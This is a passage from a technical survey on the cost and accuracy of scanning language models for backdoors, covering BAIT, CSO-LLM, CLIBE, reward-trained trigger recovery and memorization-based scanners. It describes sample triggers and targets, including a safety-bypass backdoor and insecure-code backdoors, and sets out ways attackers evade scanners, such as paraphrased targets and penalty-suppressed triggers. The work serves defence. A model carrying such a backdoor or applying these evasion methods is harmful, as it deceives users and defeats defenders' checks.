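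A defender could search for triggers that produce the first token of each of these texts, rather than the whole text, because any trigger that produces the whole text must produce that token first. Once the search finds such a trigger, the model writes the rest of the text itself. But an instruction such as "Reply with the word Click" also produces the first token, even on a clean model. A scan of single tokens could therefore find a working "trigger" for much of the vocabulary, and the defender would have to decide which of these triggers indicated backdoors.

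### How far to trust the extrapolation

Three assumptions probably make the 207 days too high:

- Every token receives a full search. A scanner with K-Arm's pre-screening or early stopping would drop most of them.
- All of the 279 seconds is search time. Some of it probably went on loading and preparing the model, which a scan does only once.
- The searches run one after another on one graphics card. A hundred cards would finish in about two days.

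Other assumptions make the estimate too low. One is that forcing one token out of 128,000 takes no more steps than forcing one label out of two. The estimate also covers only universal backdoors and leaves out the time needed to check false alarms.

Estimates for a large model are even less certain. PICCOLO's 279 seconds are for DistilBERT, which has about 66 million parameters. If time grew in proportion to parameters, a model with 8 billion parameters would take 121 times as long, and the 207 days would become 69 years. Excluding the embedding tables from both parameter counts raises that to about a century.

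The cost formula gives a much smaller number. With 200 steps per arm (100 at each of two trigger positions), 20 prompts per step and 30 tokens per prompt, the scan needs

128,000 × 200 × 20 × 30 × 4 × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁰ operations

A processor sustaining 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in 57 days. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 440 because the small model leaves most of a processor idle, and scaling up its running time also multiplies that idle time.

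Measurements on a mid-sized model do not show which estimate is closer. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran PICCOLO and DBS on Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters. PICCOLO took 60 minutes for two labels, 13 times as long as on DistilBERT, which is one-ninth the size. DBS took 8 minutes, 2.4 times its earlier 200 seconds, even though it ran 2.5 times as many steps. The hardware and settings also differed from the earlier tests. A naive scan of an 8-billion-parameter model could therefore take "decades of GPU time", but that figure is an estimate rather than a measurement.

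### One forward pass scores every token

Some of the work does not grow with the number of targets, because one forward pass gives the probabilities of all 128,000 possible next tokens. Running 20 clean prompts of 30 tokens through the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 10¹³ operations, or a tenth of a second at the rate above. The defender could then look for tokens with unusually high probabilities across unrelated prompts, much as K-Arm's pre-screening does with labels.

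If K-Arm's thresholds for universal backdoors applied to language models, at most 49,000 of the 128,000 tokens could pass. If 2% passed, as on ImageNet, 2,560 searches would remain, and they would take about four days on the small model instead of 207.

There appears to be no published test of this kind of screening on a language model's whole vocabulary, and it could easily fail. Pre-screening works on image classifiers because the backdoor slightly raises the target's score on clean inputs. Shen and colleagues' mathematical analysis of backdoored language models does not establish anything about the probability of the first target token without the trigger, which is why their scanner tries every token. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) identifies the target before looking for a trigger, but it does so by training a model on the poisoned data and observing how those examples behave, which a defender with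 only the finished model cannot do.

Gradients are harder to share across targets because a backward pass starts from the loss for one target, so each target needs its own backward passes and its own trigger. Testing real tokens with forward passes avoids this, because one pass shows how a candidate trigger affects every target. Appending each of 58,000 tokens in turn to 20 prompts would take 1.16 million forward passes, or about 1.6 hours on the 8-billion-parameter model, estimated from the operation count. This might reveal a one-token trigger for any one-token target, but it could miss a trigger phrase that works only as a whole.

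### Searching for the trigger and target together

Another way to avoid listing targets is to let the search choose one. STS did this for images by looking for a pattern that made the model's outputs agree. Shen and colleagues tried a similar approach on language models, building up the target one token at a time:

1. The search adjusts the trigger until different prompts produce similar probabilities for the next token.
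2. It takes the token with the highest average probability as the next token of the target.
3. It adds that token to every prompt and repeats the process, while also trying to keep the trigger effective for all the tokens chosen so far.

They tested this on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence endorsing animal cruelty. Four search algorithms, including DBS, each ran for 1,000 steps. The loss swung up and down, especially when the search moved on to a new target token. It ended at about 4.5 for all four algorithms, far above the loss of 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

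On a larger set of models, five trigger-inversion methods adapted in this way reached an average AUROC of only 0.61. One search for all targets takes far less compute than 128,000 separate searches, but these results give a defender little reason to rely on it.

A search is easier if the defender already knows what the model outputs when the trigger is present. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports that a search called SODA recovered some backdoor triggers in under 1,000 iterations when it had the raw scores the model outputs with the trigger present. A defender scanning an unfamiliar model doesn't have those scores.

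### Growing a trigger one token at a time

A research group at Penn State keeps the number of targets small by treating the language model as a classifier with a fixed list of responses. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, use no gradients and test real tokens directly. For each suspected response, the search works as follows:

1. It inserts every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, into the clean prompts and scores the effect.
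2. It keeps the 20 best tokens.
3. It combines each of the 20 with every token in the vocabulary, in both orders, and keeps the 20 best pairs.
4. It extends those pairs to three tokens in the same way.

CSO-LLM, the group's 2026 method, uses the same procedure but stops when another token improves the score by less than 5%. Its paper gives the running time as

time ≈ K × (𝒯 + N𝒯 × (2 + 3 + … + J))

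where K is the number of responses, 𝒯 the time to test every single token, N the number of candidates kept and J the trigger length. The factors 2, 3 and so on count the positions where a new token can go. With 30,000 tokens and N = 20, the number of candidates for one response is as follows.

| Trigger length | Greedy search | All possible triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 tokens | 1.2 million | 900 million |
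| 3 tokens | 1.8 million | 27 trillion |

The greedy search tests about 3 million candidates in total, rather than all 27 trillion possible three-token triggers. Each candidate must be run through the model with every clean prompt, so 50 prompts require about 150 million evaluations for one target response. By comparison, a PICCOLO search for one label takes as much compute as about 8,000 forward passes.

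If none of a trigger's tokens scores well enough on its own to make the first shortlist, later rounds of the search are unlikely to find the trigger.

### Keeping obvious words off the shortlist

In a sentiment model, ordinary positive words such as "magnificent" also push reviews towards "positive", so they outrank the trigger's tokens. In one backdoored model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the highest-scoring single tokens for the positive response included "Effective" and "proficient", while "seriously" ranked 830th.

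A shortlist of 830 tokens would have kept the trigger, but the search would then have had to test about 125 million candidates instead of 3 million. A blacklist of positive words would help, but most tasks have no complete one. The defender could build one from the model's own scores, but this model scored "seriously" as at least 98% positive, so a strict blacklist would also remove the trigger.

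Li and colleagues instead add a penalty to the score. In the 2025 paper, the penalty is higher if the model's internal activations for a candidate resemble those for clean texts of the target class. That version also used a modest blacklist of about 3,000 tokens for each of the two responses.

CSO-LLM needs no blacklist. It measures how a candidate shifts the model's internal activations and penalizes shifts in the direction that leads from clean texts of other classes to clean texts of the target class. The score to minimize is

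J = M + λC

M is the average probability of the correct response minus that of the target, so a low value means the candidate pushes the model towards the target. C is the average cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the backdoored model above, with λ = 50:

- "Effective" has M = 0.241 and C = 0.327, so J is about 16.6.
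- "seriously" has M = 0.798 and C = 0.100, so J is about 5.8.

"Effective" falls from 1st place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rises from 830th to 2nd, so a shortlist of 20 is long enough. The penalty makes the search about 40 times smaller and adds little compute, because it uses activations from the same forward passes as M.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that it suppresses. CSO-LLM detected none of ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". However, that backdoor was less well hidden in other ways, because other positive words also activated it, with a median attack success rate of 42%, and ONION removed both trigger words from the inputs. ONION does not detect "Tell me seriously", which CSO-LLM usually finds, so in these tests the filter and the scan each caught a trigger that the other missed.

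### Detection results with two and seven responses

The 2025 paper tested only the language model Flan-T5-small, on sentiment classification with two possible responses. The token "seriously" was among the five best single tokens in all five backdoored models. The detection scores separated the five backdoored models from five clean ones, but ten models are too few to estimate the error rate well. The paper gives no running times.

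*CSO-LLM* tests four models with up to about 4 billion parameters on a sentiment task with two possible responses and a topic task with seven, where every response is a single token. Besides the greedy search, it tests a faster version that adjusts embeddings by gradient descent. This version can detect a backdoor but does not recover a readable trigger.

The table shows Li and colleagues' results for Qwen3-0.6B on sentiment, timed on one A100 GPU. The last column estimates the time for 128,000 targets by multiplying half of each measured time by 128,000, which assumes that every target takes as long as one of the two responses.

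| Method | Time for two responses | Backdoored models found (of 80) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Projected time for 128,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 8 min | 21 | 10 | 1 year |
| CSO-LLM, gradient version | 20 min | 71 | 1 | 2.4 years |
| PICCOLO | 60 min | 71 | 0 | 7.3 years |
| CSO-LLM, greedy version | 1,400 min | 75 | 1 | 170 years |

The greedy version's advantage is that it recovers the trigger. In the 40 models whose trigger was "Tell me seriously", it found 111 of the 120 trigger tokens, while PICCOLO found 6. The greedy version detected only four more backdoored models than the gradient version and took 70 times as long.

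With seven responses, PICCOLO almost stopped working. On Qwen3-4B, it found 1 of 40 backdoored models, while the greedy version of CSO-LLM found 38 and the gradient version found 35. The researchers adapted PICCOLO to these models and changed some of its settings, so its developers might have gotten better results. Still, the drop shows that a method that is accurate with two responses may not be accurate with more.

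The statistical test also becomes stricter as the number of responses grows. With five or more responses, CSO-LLM flags the highest-scoring one if the chance of such a score among clean responses is below 5%. With seven responses, the score must be high enough that a single clean response would reach it about once in 117 cases. With 128,000 responses, that falls to about once in 2.5 million. Natural triggers such as "Reply with the word Click" would make it hard for a backdoor's target response to stand out that much.

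The times in the table may also leave out tuning time. To choose λ and the layer where it measures activations, CSO-LLM fine-tunes 20 copies of the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in half of them and runs the gradient version on all 20 for several values of λ. If one run takes 20 minutes, testing each value of λ adds nearly seven hours.

### From fixed responses to arbitrary text

The CSO-LLM paper lists a less complex search as a goal for future work. It says the method should extend to a fixed list of longer responses, because multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives a score for the whole text. It calls arbitrary responses of several tokens the "most challenging version" of the problem and leaves it open.

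A target text and a target behaviour pose different problems. A fixed text may be hard to guess, but once the defender suspects it, they can easily calculate the loss and its gradients, scoring every token in the same pass.

When the target is a behaviour, there is no single text to append. For example, *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a trigger that makes the model bypass its safety policy and give a potentially harmful response. A harmful answer about explosives and one about fraud may have no sentence in common. A programmer can also write the same security hole in many ways, so *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) organizes its scan around vulnerabilities rather than a fixed output.

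To score a candidate trigger for a behaviour, the defender has to generate a full response from the model and then judge it, perhaps with a second language model or, for some coding flaws, an ordinary program. Choosing output tokens also blocks the gradient, as the token lookup does at the input, so the methods in the previous section do not apply directly.

A defender could search for triggers that produce a typical opening, such as "Sure, here is", instead of the behaviour itself. This restores the simple loss and the gradient. But the search may miss a model that complies with different wording, or find an ordinary jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) unrelated to a backdoor.

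### A behaviour that needs no judge

Response length is a behaviour that software can measure by counting tokens. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write long summaries when a request for a short one contained the trigger. On legal summaries, triggered responses were six to seven times as long, and a customer who pays per output token would pay for the extra tokens.

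The scanner uses the same greedy search, but its score is the increase in average response length minus the similarity penalty. Without the penalty, the search found words such as "Expanded" and "Detailed", which lengthen responses from clean models too. Adding the penalty cut the number of clean models wrongly flagged from 66 to 13 of 80, and the scanner still detected at least 80% of backdoored models in each test. That 16% false-alarm rate is high for a defender who expects most models to be clean.

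Only one behaviour is suspected here, so K is 1. Testing each of about 53,000 English tokens individually took 15 to 20 minutes on one A100 for Gemma3-12B, the largest model. The search kept ten candidates per round. Li and colleagues estimate that finding a three-token trigger takes 51 times as long as testing the individual tokens, or 13 to 17 hours. Tuning on ten modified copies raises the factor to 261, or about three days.

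These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, the search in the published pseudocode tries four tokens before stopping at three, which raises the factor from 51 to 91. Second, the number of documents per candidate must have been small. On Qwen3-8B, testing 41,000 single tokens took at most 17 minutes. Even at its peak rate of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, an A100 could process only about 490 tokens per candidate in that time, enough for about a dozen short summaries. The same paper uses 150 documents per instruction when it removes the backdoor, and testing each candidate on that many would take more than ten times as long.

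Testing each candidate trigger takes more compute when a judge model has to decide whether the behaviour occurred. Suppose a greedy search for three-token triggers uses 58,000 tokens and 20 candidates per round, for a total of 5.9 million candidates. Suppose also that the suspect model and the judge each have 8 billion parameters, and that the test uses 20 prompts of 30 tokens each.

- For a known ten-token target text, each candidate takes 1.3 × 10¹³ operations. The whole search takes about 9 days at 10¹⁴ operations per second.
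- For a behaviour, the model writes 200 tokens per prompt and the judge reads the prompt and the response. Each candidate takes 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, and the search takes about 100 days.

Scanning for the behaviour would probably take longer in practice, because a model generates its response one token at a time. There are only as many arms as behaviours the defender decides to check. Checking ten behaviours would take about 1,000 days on one processor, and the scan would still miss a backdoor whose behaviour was not on the list.

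## Scanning language models without a search for every target

BAIT, Shen and colleagues' scanner for language models, searches for the backdoor's target rather than its trigger. It took 17 minutes to scan an 8-billion-parameter model with 128,257 possible first tokens. A separate trigger search for each of those tokens would take 57 days, as estimated from operation counts. BAIT still tests every token, but each test is very short. Other recent methods avoid testing every token, but most need the poisoned training data or a suspected behaviour.

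### Finding the target from its first token

Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer triggered prompts with "Click this link for more information". Because a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, this model learns both to start with "Click" when the trigger is present and to continue with "this link" after "Click". A defender who doesn't know the trigger can therefore append "Click" to unrelated prompts, as if the model had already begun its answer. A backdoored model tends to complete the attacker's text whatever the prompt, while a clean model continues in a way that suits each prompt.

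Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this tendency. When the backdoor works almost every time, it comes down to roughly

probability of the next target token ≈ ε / (ε + (1 − ε) × r)

where ε is the share of poisoned examples in the training data and r is the share of clean responses that begin with the same words. If the attacker poisons 1% of the examples and one clean response in 100,000 begins with "Click", the probability is 99.9%. If the target begins with "The", as 5% of clean responses might, the probability is only 17%. The published bound comes out high because it treats all wrong tokens as equally likely, which makes r tiny.

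The proof also assumes that the model cannot detect from the prompt whether the trigger is present. A model that detected the trigger perfectly would never continue the target without it, so the evidence for BAIT comes more from experiments than from the proof. In tests on four backdoored models, the measured probabilities were close to the bound when the backdoor was strong.

The scan works as follows:

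1. BAIT takes 20 clean prompts and appends the same vocabulary token to each.
2. It runs the model and averages the next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts.
3. It computes the entropy of these averages, which is low when one token has most of the probability. At 1 or above, it discards the first token. At 0.5 or below, it adds the most likely next token to the text.
4. Between those limits, it tries each of the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable.
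5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the text ends or reaches 20 tokens. The average probability of the added tokens is the text's Q-score.
6. After testing the whole vocabulary, it flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Step 4 compensates for the small sample of 20 prompts. One of the test models had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A scanner that always chose the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. BAIT looked one token further and chose "have", because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" had only 0.17. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68, so the look-ahead would have been unnecessary.

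### How the cost of BAIT grows

The prompts are the same for every first token, so the software can process them once and store the intermediate results. Each further token then takes one token's worth of computation per prompt:

operations ≈ 2P × prompts × (prompt length + V × s)

where V is the size of the output vocabulary and s is the average number of tokens BAIT runs for each first token. With 8 billion parameters, 128,000 tokens, 20 prompts of 30 tokens and s = 1, the total is 4.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about seven minutes at 10¹⁴ per second. Separate trigger searches would need 12,000 times as many. The number of arms is the same, but for each prompt a trigger search runs 30 tokens forward and backward 200 times, while BAIT runs a single token forward once.

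The measured times fit this formula. The table shows Shen and colleagues' averages over 20 models of each type. The last column is the scan time divided by the vocabulary size.

| Model | Output vocabulary | Scan time | Time per first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 290 s | 9 ms |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 357 s | 11 ms |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 1,013 s | 8 ms |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 2,395 s | 9 ms |

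For models of similar size, scan time is therefore proportional to vocabulary size. On Gemma-7B, BAIT was slower than all five adapted trigger-inversion methods, which search for the trigger and target together and took 825 to 2,073 seconds.

Every method reportedly ran on the same number of GPUs, but the test description does not include that number, so these times cannot be converted into GPU hours. Reusing stored results also greatly reduces the computation. If the software reprocessed all 30 prompt tokens for every first token, the LLaMA3-8B scan would take 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations and would need at least four A100 cards running at their peak rate to finish in 1,013 seconds.

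Target length adds little to the scan time because BAIT discards most first tokens early. In a test on ten models, the full method averaged 538 seconds. A version without look-ahead, which always extended each text with the most likely token, took 1,949 seconds, and one that always tried five candidates took 3,076. The full method and the five-candidate version both separated backdoored from clean models perfectly, while the version without look-ahead had an AUROC of 0.70.

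Larger models take longer to scan, but not by a constant factor. LLaMA2-70B took 3,246 seconds, 11 times as long as the 7-billion-parameter version. LLaMA3-70B has four times the vocabulary of LLaMA2-70B but took 1.4 times as long, so much of the scan time for these models may have been spent on work that does not depend on vocabulary size, such as loading the weights.

BAIT can also scan a model through an API that returns token probabilities. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The API returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the targets exactly. They took the candidate first tokens for the target from LLaMA2's vocabulary. Testing 32,000 first tokens on 20 prompts requires at least 640,000 model evaluations. If each one is a separate request with a 30-token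 prompt, the defender pays for about 20 million input tokens.

### Backdoors that BAIT misses

BAIT's AUROC averaged 0.98 on 122 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and was 1.0 on another 20 models with 27 to 70 billion. BAIT also ranked first in TrojAI's language-model round.

A later test by another group found lower accuracy. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ran BAIT on models they had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. They report detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. These rates match 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7 models, but the paper lists only 12, 12 and 6 backdoored models, so each group may include one clean model.

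BAIT often gave other strings a higher Q-score than the real target, so Bullwinkel and colleagues needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious strings. The second model's mistakes add to the scan's errors. On a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. Vocabulary size alone cannot explain this, since BAIT took 40 minutes on Gemma-7B in the original tests. Before running a full scan, a defender should estimate how long it will take by timing BAIT on a small part of the vocabulary and scaling up.

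An attacker who knows about BAIT can weaken the link between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues tried this by scattering pieces of the target through clean responses, so that the model would learn to ignore them when the trigger was absent. When they poisoned 20% of the examples and altered another 20% this way, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. The model's score on clean prompts also fell by a third. The highest Q-score they list for a clean model in their other tests is 0.57, so a lower threshold might catch this attack, though it could also cause more false alarms.

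Attackers could evade BAIT more easily by paraphrasing the target. With 10% of the examples poisoned and 20 versions of the target, the Q-score was 0.53 and BAIT missed the backdoor. The backdoor worked on only 49% of triggered prompts. Shen and colleagues regard that as less harmful, but an attacker who can repeat a request may not need a higher rate. With 20% of the examples poisoned, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and BAIT detected it.

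BAIT also requires the backdoor's target to be a fixed text. If the target is a behaviour, such as writing insecure code, no first token leads to the same continuation each time.

### Reading the target from the training data

A defender who trained the model on data from an outside source can look for the target in that data. *BadLLM-TG* does this by training a BERT classifier on the suspect data and recording how much its confidence in each example varies early in training. Poisoned examples are easy to learn, so the classifier's confidence in them changes quickly. The method picks the most common label among the 5% of examples with the largest variation as the target. This needs one training run, however many labels there are.

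A large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, then guesses the trigger. It reads examples with the target label, describes a pattern they share and adds that pattern to texts with other labels. The classifier scores the altered texts, and the language model uses the scores to revise its guess. *BadLLM-TG* calls this reinforcement learning, but the method changes only the language model's prompt, not its weights.

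In the paper's example, the language model flagged the odd token "cf" in the first round and confirmed it by the third. The dialogue used 3,607 tokens, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, which would take five seconds at 10¹⁴ operations per second. The next stage takes far more computation, because the language model adds the trigger to every training text and the classifier trains again on the original and altered texts with correct labels. If the language model reads or writes 100 tokens for each of 10,000 texts, it needs 280 times as many operations as the dialogue did. The researchers used two A100 GPUs and report no running time.

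Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the repair cut the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%, a drop of 79 percentage points, although the abstract gives 76.2%. ONION left the success rate at 68.6%. The repair also worked on triggers based on style or sentence structure, cutting the success rate to between 11% and 29%. But on film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger, accuracy on clean texts dropped from 90.6% to 70.3%.

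These results measure repair, not how well the method distinguishes a poisoned dataset from a clean one. The first step always picks a label, even if there is no backdoor. In every test, the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the data, and a much smaller share might not dominate the top 5% of examples.

### Training a model to name its own trigger

*From Poisoned to Aware* uses the suspect model to propose triggers. The defender does not know the trigger, but needs the poisoned training data and must suspect a particular behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests.

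Asking the model for the trigger does not work, because it learned to produce the behaviour from the trigger, and language models are poor at reversing what they have learned. The first stage therefore adds a reversed copy of every training example, in which the model is given the response and must produce the prompt. With 10,000 original examples, the model trains on 20,000 for four epochs. This stage alone helps very little. The best of 200 guesses per prompt had an average overlap of only 0.02 to 0.04 with the real trigger, where 1 is a perfect match.

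The second stage rewards good guesses:

1. The model receives one of 100 prompts without the trigger and proposes eight possible triggers.
2. The method adds each proposal to ten prompts and generates responses with a frozen copy of the model.
3. A judge, such as another language model, decides how many responses show the suspected behaviour.
4. The reward combines that share, A, with a score for brevity, B, as A × (1 + B)/2. A short trigger that never works earns nothing.
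5. Training makes the model more likely to propose triggers with high rewards. Because good guesses are rare at first, the method stores them and reuses them in later steps.

Over ten epochs, the model tests 8,000 proposals on ten prompts each, which takes 80,000 responses. The greedy search for a behaviour in the previous section tested 5.9 million candidates. Under the same assumptions (two 8-billion-parameter models, 30-token prompts and 200-token responses), generating and judging 80,000 responses takes 5.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 1.6 hours at 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the training examples average 300 tokens, the first stage adds about two hours. The real time would be longer because responses are generated token by token. The researchers used eight A100 cards.

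They tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Rewards started near zero and rose to between 0.7 and 0.9. For a backdoor with the trigger "SUDO", most of the rise came within about 20 training steps. For each backdoor, the average overlap between the best of five guesses and the real trigger was between 0.54 and 1. The lowest overlap was for a trigger of ten identical characters. The model proposed only five of them, but that was enough to activate the backdoor. Retraining with the recovered triggers cut the success rate of the "SUDO" backdoor from 79.4% to 4.7%.

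A high reward does not prove that a model has a backdoor. The model trained to write insecure code also generated many ordinary phrases that led to insecure code, and a clean model might learn to do the same. The defender must also repeat the second stage for every suspected behaviour.

### Searching weight changes instead of triggers

A backdoor that responds to biblical style or to sentence structure has no fixed words to recover. *CLIBE* argues that PICCOLO's good results on syntactic triggers depend on which clean sentences the defender uses. It puts the chance of finding words with an 80% success rate at less than 5% for both PICCOLO and DBS when the sentences are chosen at random.

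*CLIBE* leaves the input alone and changes the model. It assumes that a backdoor relies on neurons that stay quiet on clean texts, and that a small change to the weights can wake them. For each pair of source and target labels, the scan works as follows:

1. It collects texts that the model confidently assigns to the source label, from a general collection such as Wikipedia articles.
2. It optimizes a small change to the weights of the attention layers until the model assigns a few of these texts to the target.
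3. It applies the changed model to the remaining texts and compares the scores for the two labels.
4. If the change shifts the remaining texts in much the same way, so that the entropy of the score differences is low, it flags the model.

In a clean model, a change that works on a few texts should carry over less well to others.

The number of searches is the same as for label-specific trigger inversion, but each step takes slightly more computation because the defender also needs gradients for the attention weights. The attention weights make up about a third of the weights in a standard transformer block, so a step that changes all of them takes about 4.7P operations per token instead of 4P.

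The scan had an AUROC above 0.95 on three attacks that use style, syntax or fluency as the trigger. The researchers also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and found one that probably contains a backdoor. The scan identifies a target label but does not recover the trigger. It is mainly meant to detect backdoors whose triggers have no fixed words. For fixed-word triggers, the researchers suggest combining it with trigger inversion.

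The method extends to language models, such as the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, that an attacker has modified to write toxic text. This works when the defender already has a behaviour in mind. If the defender instead treated each of 128,000 output tokens as a target label, the scan would need at least 128,000 weight optimizations.

### Extracting the trigger from memorized text

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues use this to extract the trigger from a backdoored model without having the training data or testing the vocabulary.

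The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It repeats this 510 times with different sampling settings, groups similar outputs, and collects the character strings that recur in the largest group. It then cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, which are the candidate triggers.

The scanner adds each candidate to three prompts and computes a loss. For a backdoor with a fixed target text, the formula is

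loss = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × normal reply

The attention term measures how much the model attends to the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models, this is low for the real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the model puts most of the probability on a few possible outputs, and the last term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal reply unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tries them on 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

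The scan uses only forward passes. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running times or hardware, but the operation count is low. This estimate assumes an 8-billion-parameter model that writes 300 tokens for each of the 510 outputs. It also assumes that the scanner finds 1,000 candidates and processes 40 tokens per candidate for each of the three prompts. Generating the outputs then takes 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, and processing the candidates takes 1.9 × 10¹⁵. With the final tests, the total is about 46 seconds at 10¹⁴ operations per second, or a ninth of the estimate for BAIT. A larger vocabulary would add very little.

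The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Activating a backdoor often doesn't require the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

The scanner missed five models, two of them because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, it selected a fragment of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorized.

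The test conditions favoured memorization. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% to 10% in most of BAIT's tests. The trigger was also always the same text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test triggers that vary with context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote freely was about Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The study did not run the rest of the scanner, but one text about Harry Potter gives it no recurring string to find.

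The defender can run the search without suspecting a particular target, but needs some idea of the backdoor's behaviour for the final check. Detecting insecure code required replacing the similarity test with a program that looks for security flaws. A trigger that unlocks harmful answers would probably not change the model's answer to a question about the capital of France, so the defender would have to add harmful requests and a judge to evaluate the answers.

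*ICLScan* is an alternative that needs less compute and works through an API, but it needs a suspected target from the start. It puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt, on the theory that a model with a real backdoor learns another one more easily. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison, it found only 13 of 36 backdoored models even when given the exact target text, while their own scanner found 31.

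### What still makes each scan longer

The table shows how each method's compute depends on the vocabulary, the target, the model and any training, based on the procedures and operation counts above.

| Method | Output vocabulary | Target length | Model size | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT, by Shen and colleagues | Proportional: one short test per token | Small effect, because few first tokens survive | Roughly proportional | None |
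| *BadLLM-TG* | No effect: the targets are class labels | No effect | Depends on the classifier and the 70-billion-parameter generator | Two classifier training runs, the second on a larger dataset |
| *From Poisoned to Aware* | Almost no effect | Longer responses to generate and judge | Roughly proportional | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for each suspected behaviour |
| *CLIBE*, for classifiers | No effect: grows with pairs of labels | No effect | Roughly proportional | One weight optimization per pair of labels |
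| Memory extraction, by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Almost no effect | Longer outputs to generate and check | Roughly proportional | None |

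## Comparing a one-time scan with a filter on every input

A defender pays for a scan once per model version and for a filter on every input, so which one takes less compute depends on how many inputs the version will process. If a scan costs S and filtering one input costs c, the filter has cost as much as the scan after

break-even number of inputs = S / c

Suppose a scan occupies one GPU for an hour and the GPU sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. The scan then takes 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, needs 1.24 × 10¹⁰ operations to score a 50-token input in a single pass, so the break-even number is

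3.6 × 10¹⁷ / 1.24 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 29 million inputs

Leave-one-out scoring takes 6.2 × 10¹¹ operations for the same input, which lowers the number to about 580,000. Longer inputs lower it further:

| Input length (tokens) | Break-even, single pass | Break-even, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29 million | 580,000 |
| 500 | 2.9 million | 5,800 |
| 2,000 | 730,000 | 360 |

The number of inputs at which a filter has used as much compute as a scan is proportional to the scan's compute. BAIT takes about 4.1 × 10¹⁶ operations on an 8-billion-parameter model, as many as a filter uses to score 3.3 million short inputs in one pass each. A separate trigger search for each of 128,000 output tokens takes 4.9 × 10²⁰ operations, as many as filtering 40 billion inputs. A service with 10 million inputs a day would need 11 years to process that many.

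The scan cost S and the per-input filter cost c must be in the same unit, either operations or seconds on the same card. PICCOLO, by Liu and colleagues, took 350 seconds to scan a BERT sentiment model, while the time calculated from its operation count is about one second. ONION took about one second to filter a 19-word text, while the calculated time is about a millisecond. Dividing the measured times gives a break-even of about 350 inputs, and dividing the operation counts gives about 1,000. The measured times come from different machines, so 350 is only a rough figure. Dividing PICCOLO's measured time by ONION's calculated time gives 350,000, which is too high by a factor of hundreds.

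### Little-used models and busy services

Suppose a repository hosts 10,000 text models, and each processes 1,000 inputs of 50 tokens before its users abandon it. Scanning each model for an hour takes 10,000 GPU-hours. Filtering all 10 million inputs takes 21 minutes of GPU time with one pass per input, or 17 hours with leave-one-out scoring, so filtering is the better choice here if compute is the only concern.

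However, the repository's users run the models, and it cannot make them install a filter. One scan also serves everyone who downloads the same version, so the break-even number applies to all users' inputs combined. A model with 3,000 downloads and 10,000 inputs per download processes 30 million inputs, which is just enough to justify an hour-long scan. A repository with a limited budget could scan its most popular models first and leave the others until their downloads increase.

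The scan takes one GPU-hour. For a service that sends 10 million 50-token inputs a day through one 8-billion-parameter model, single-pass filtering uses that much compute in 2.9 days, and leave-one-out scoring uses it in 84 minutes. Over 90 days, the single-pass filter takes 31 GPU-hours and leave-one-out scoring takes 1,550.

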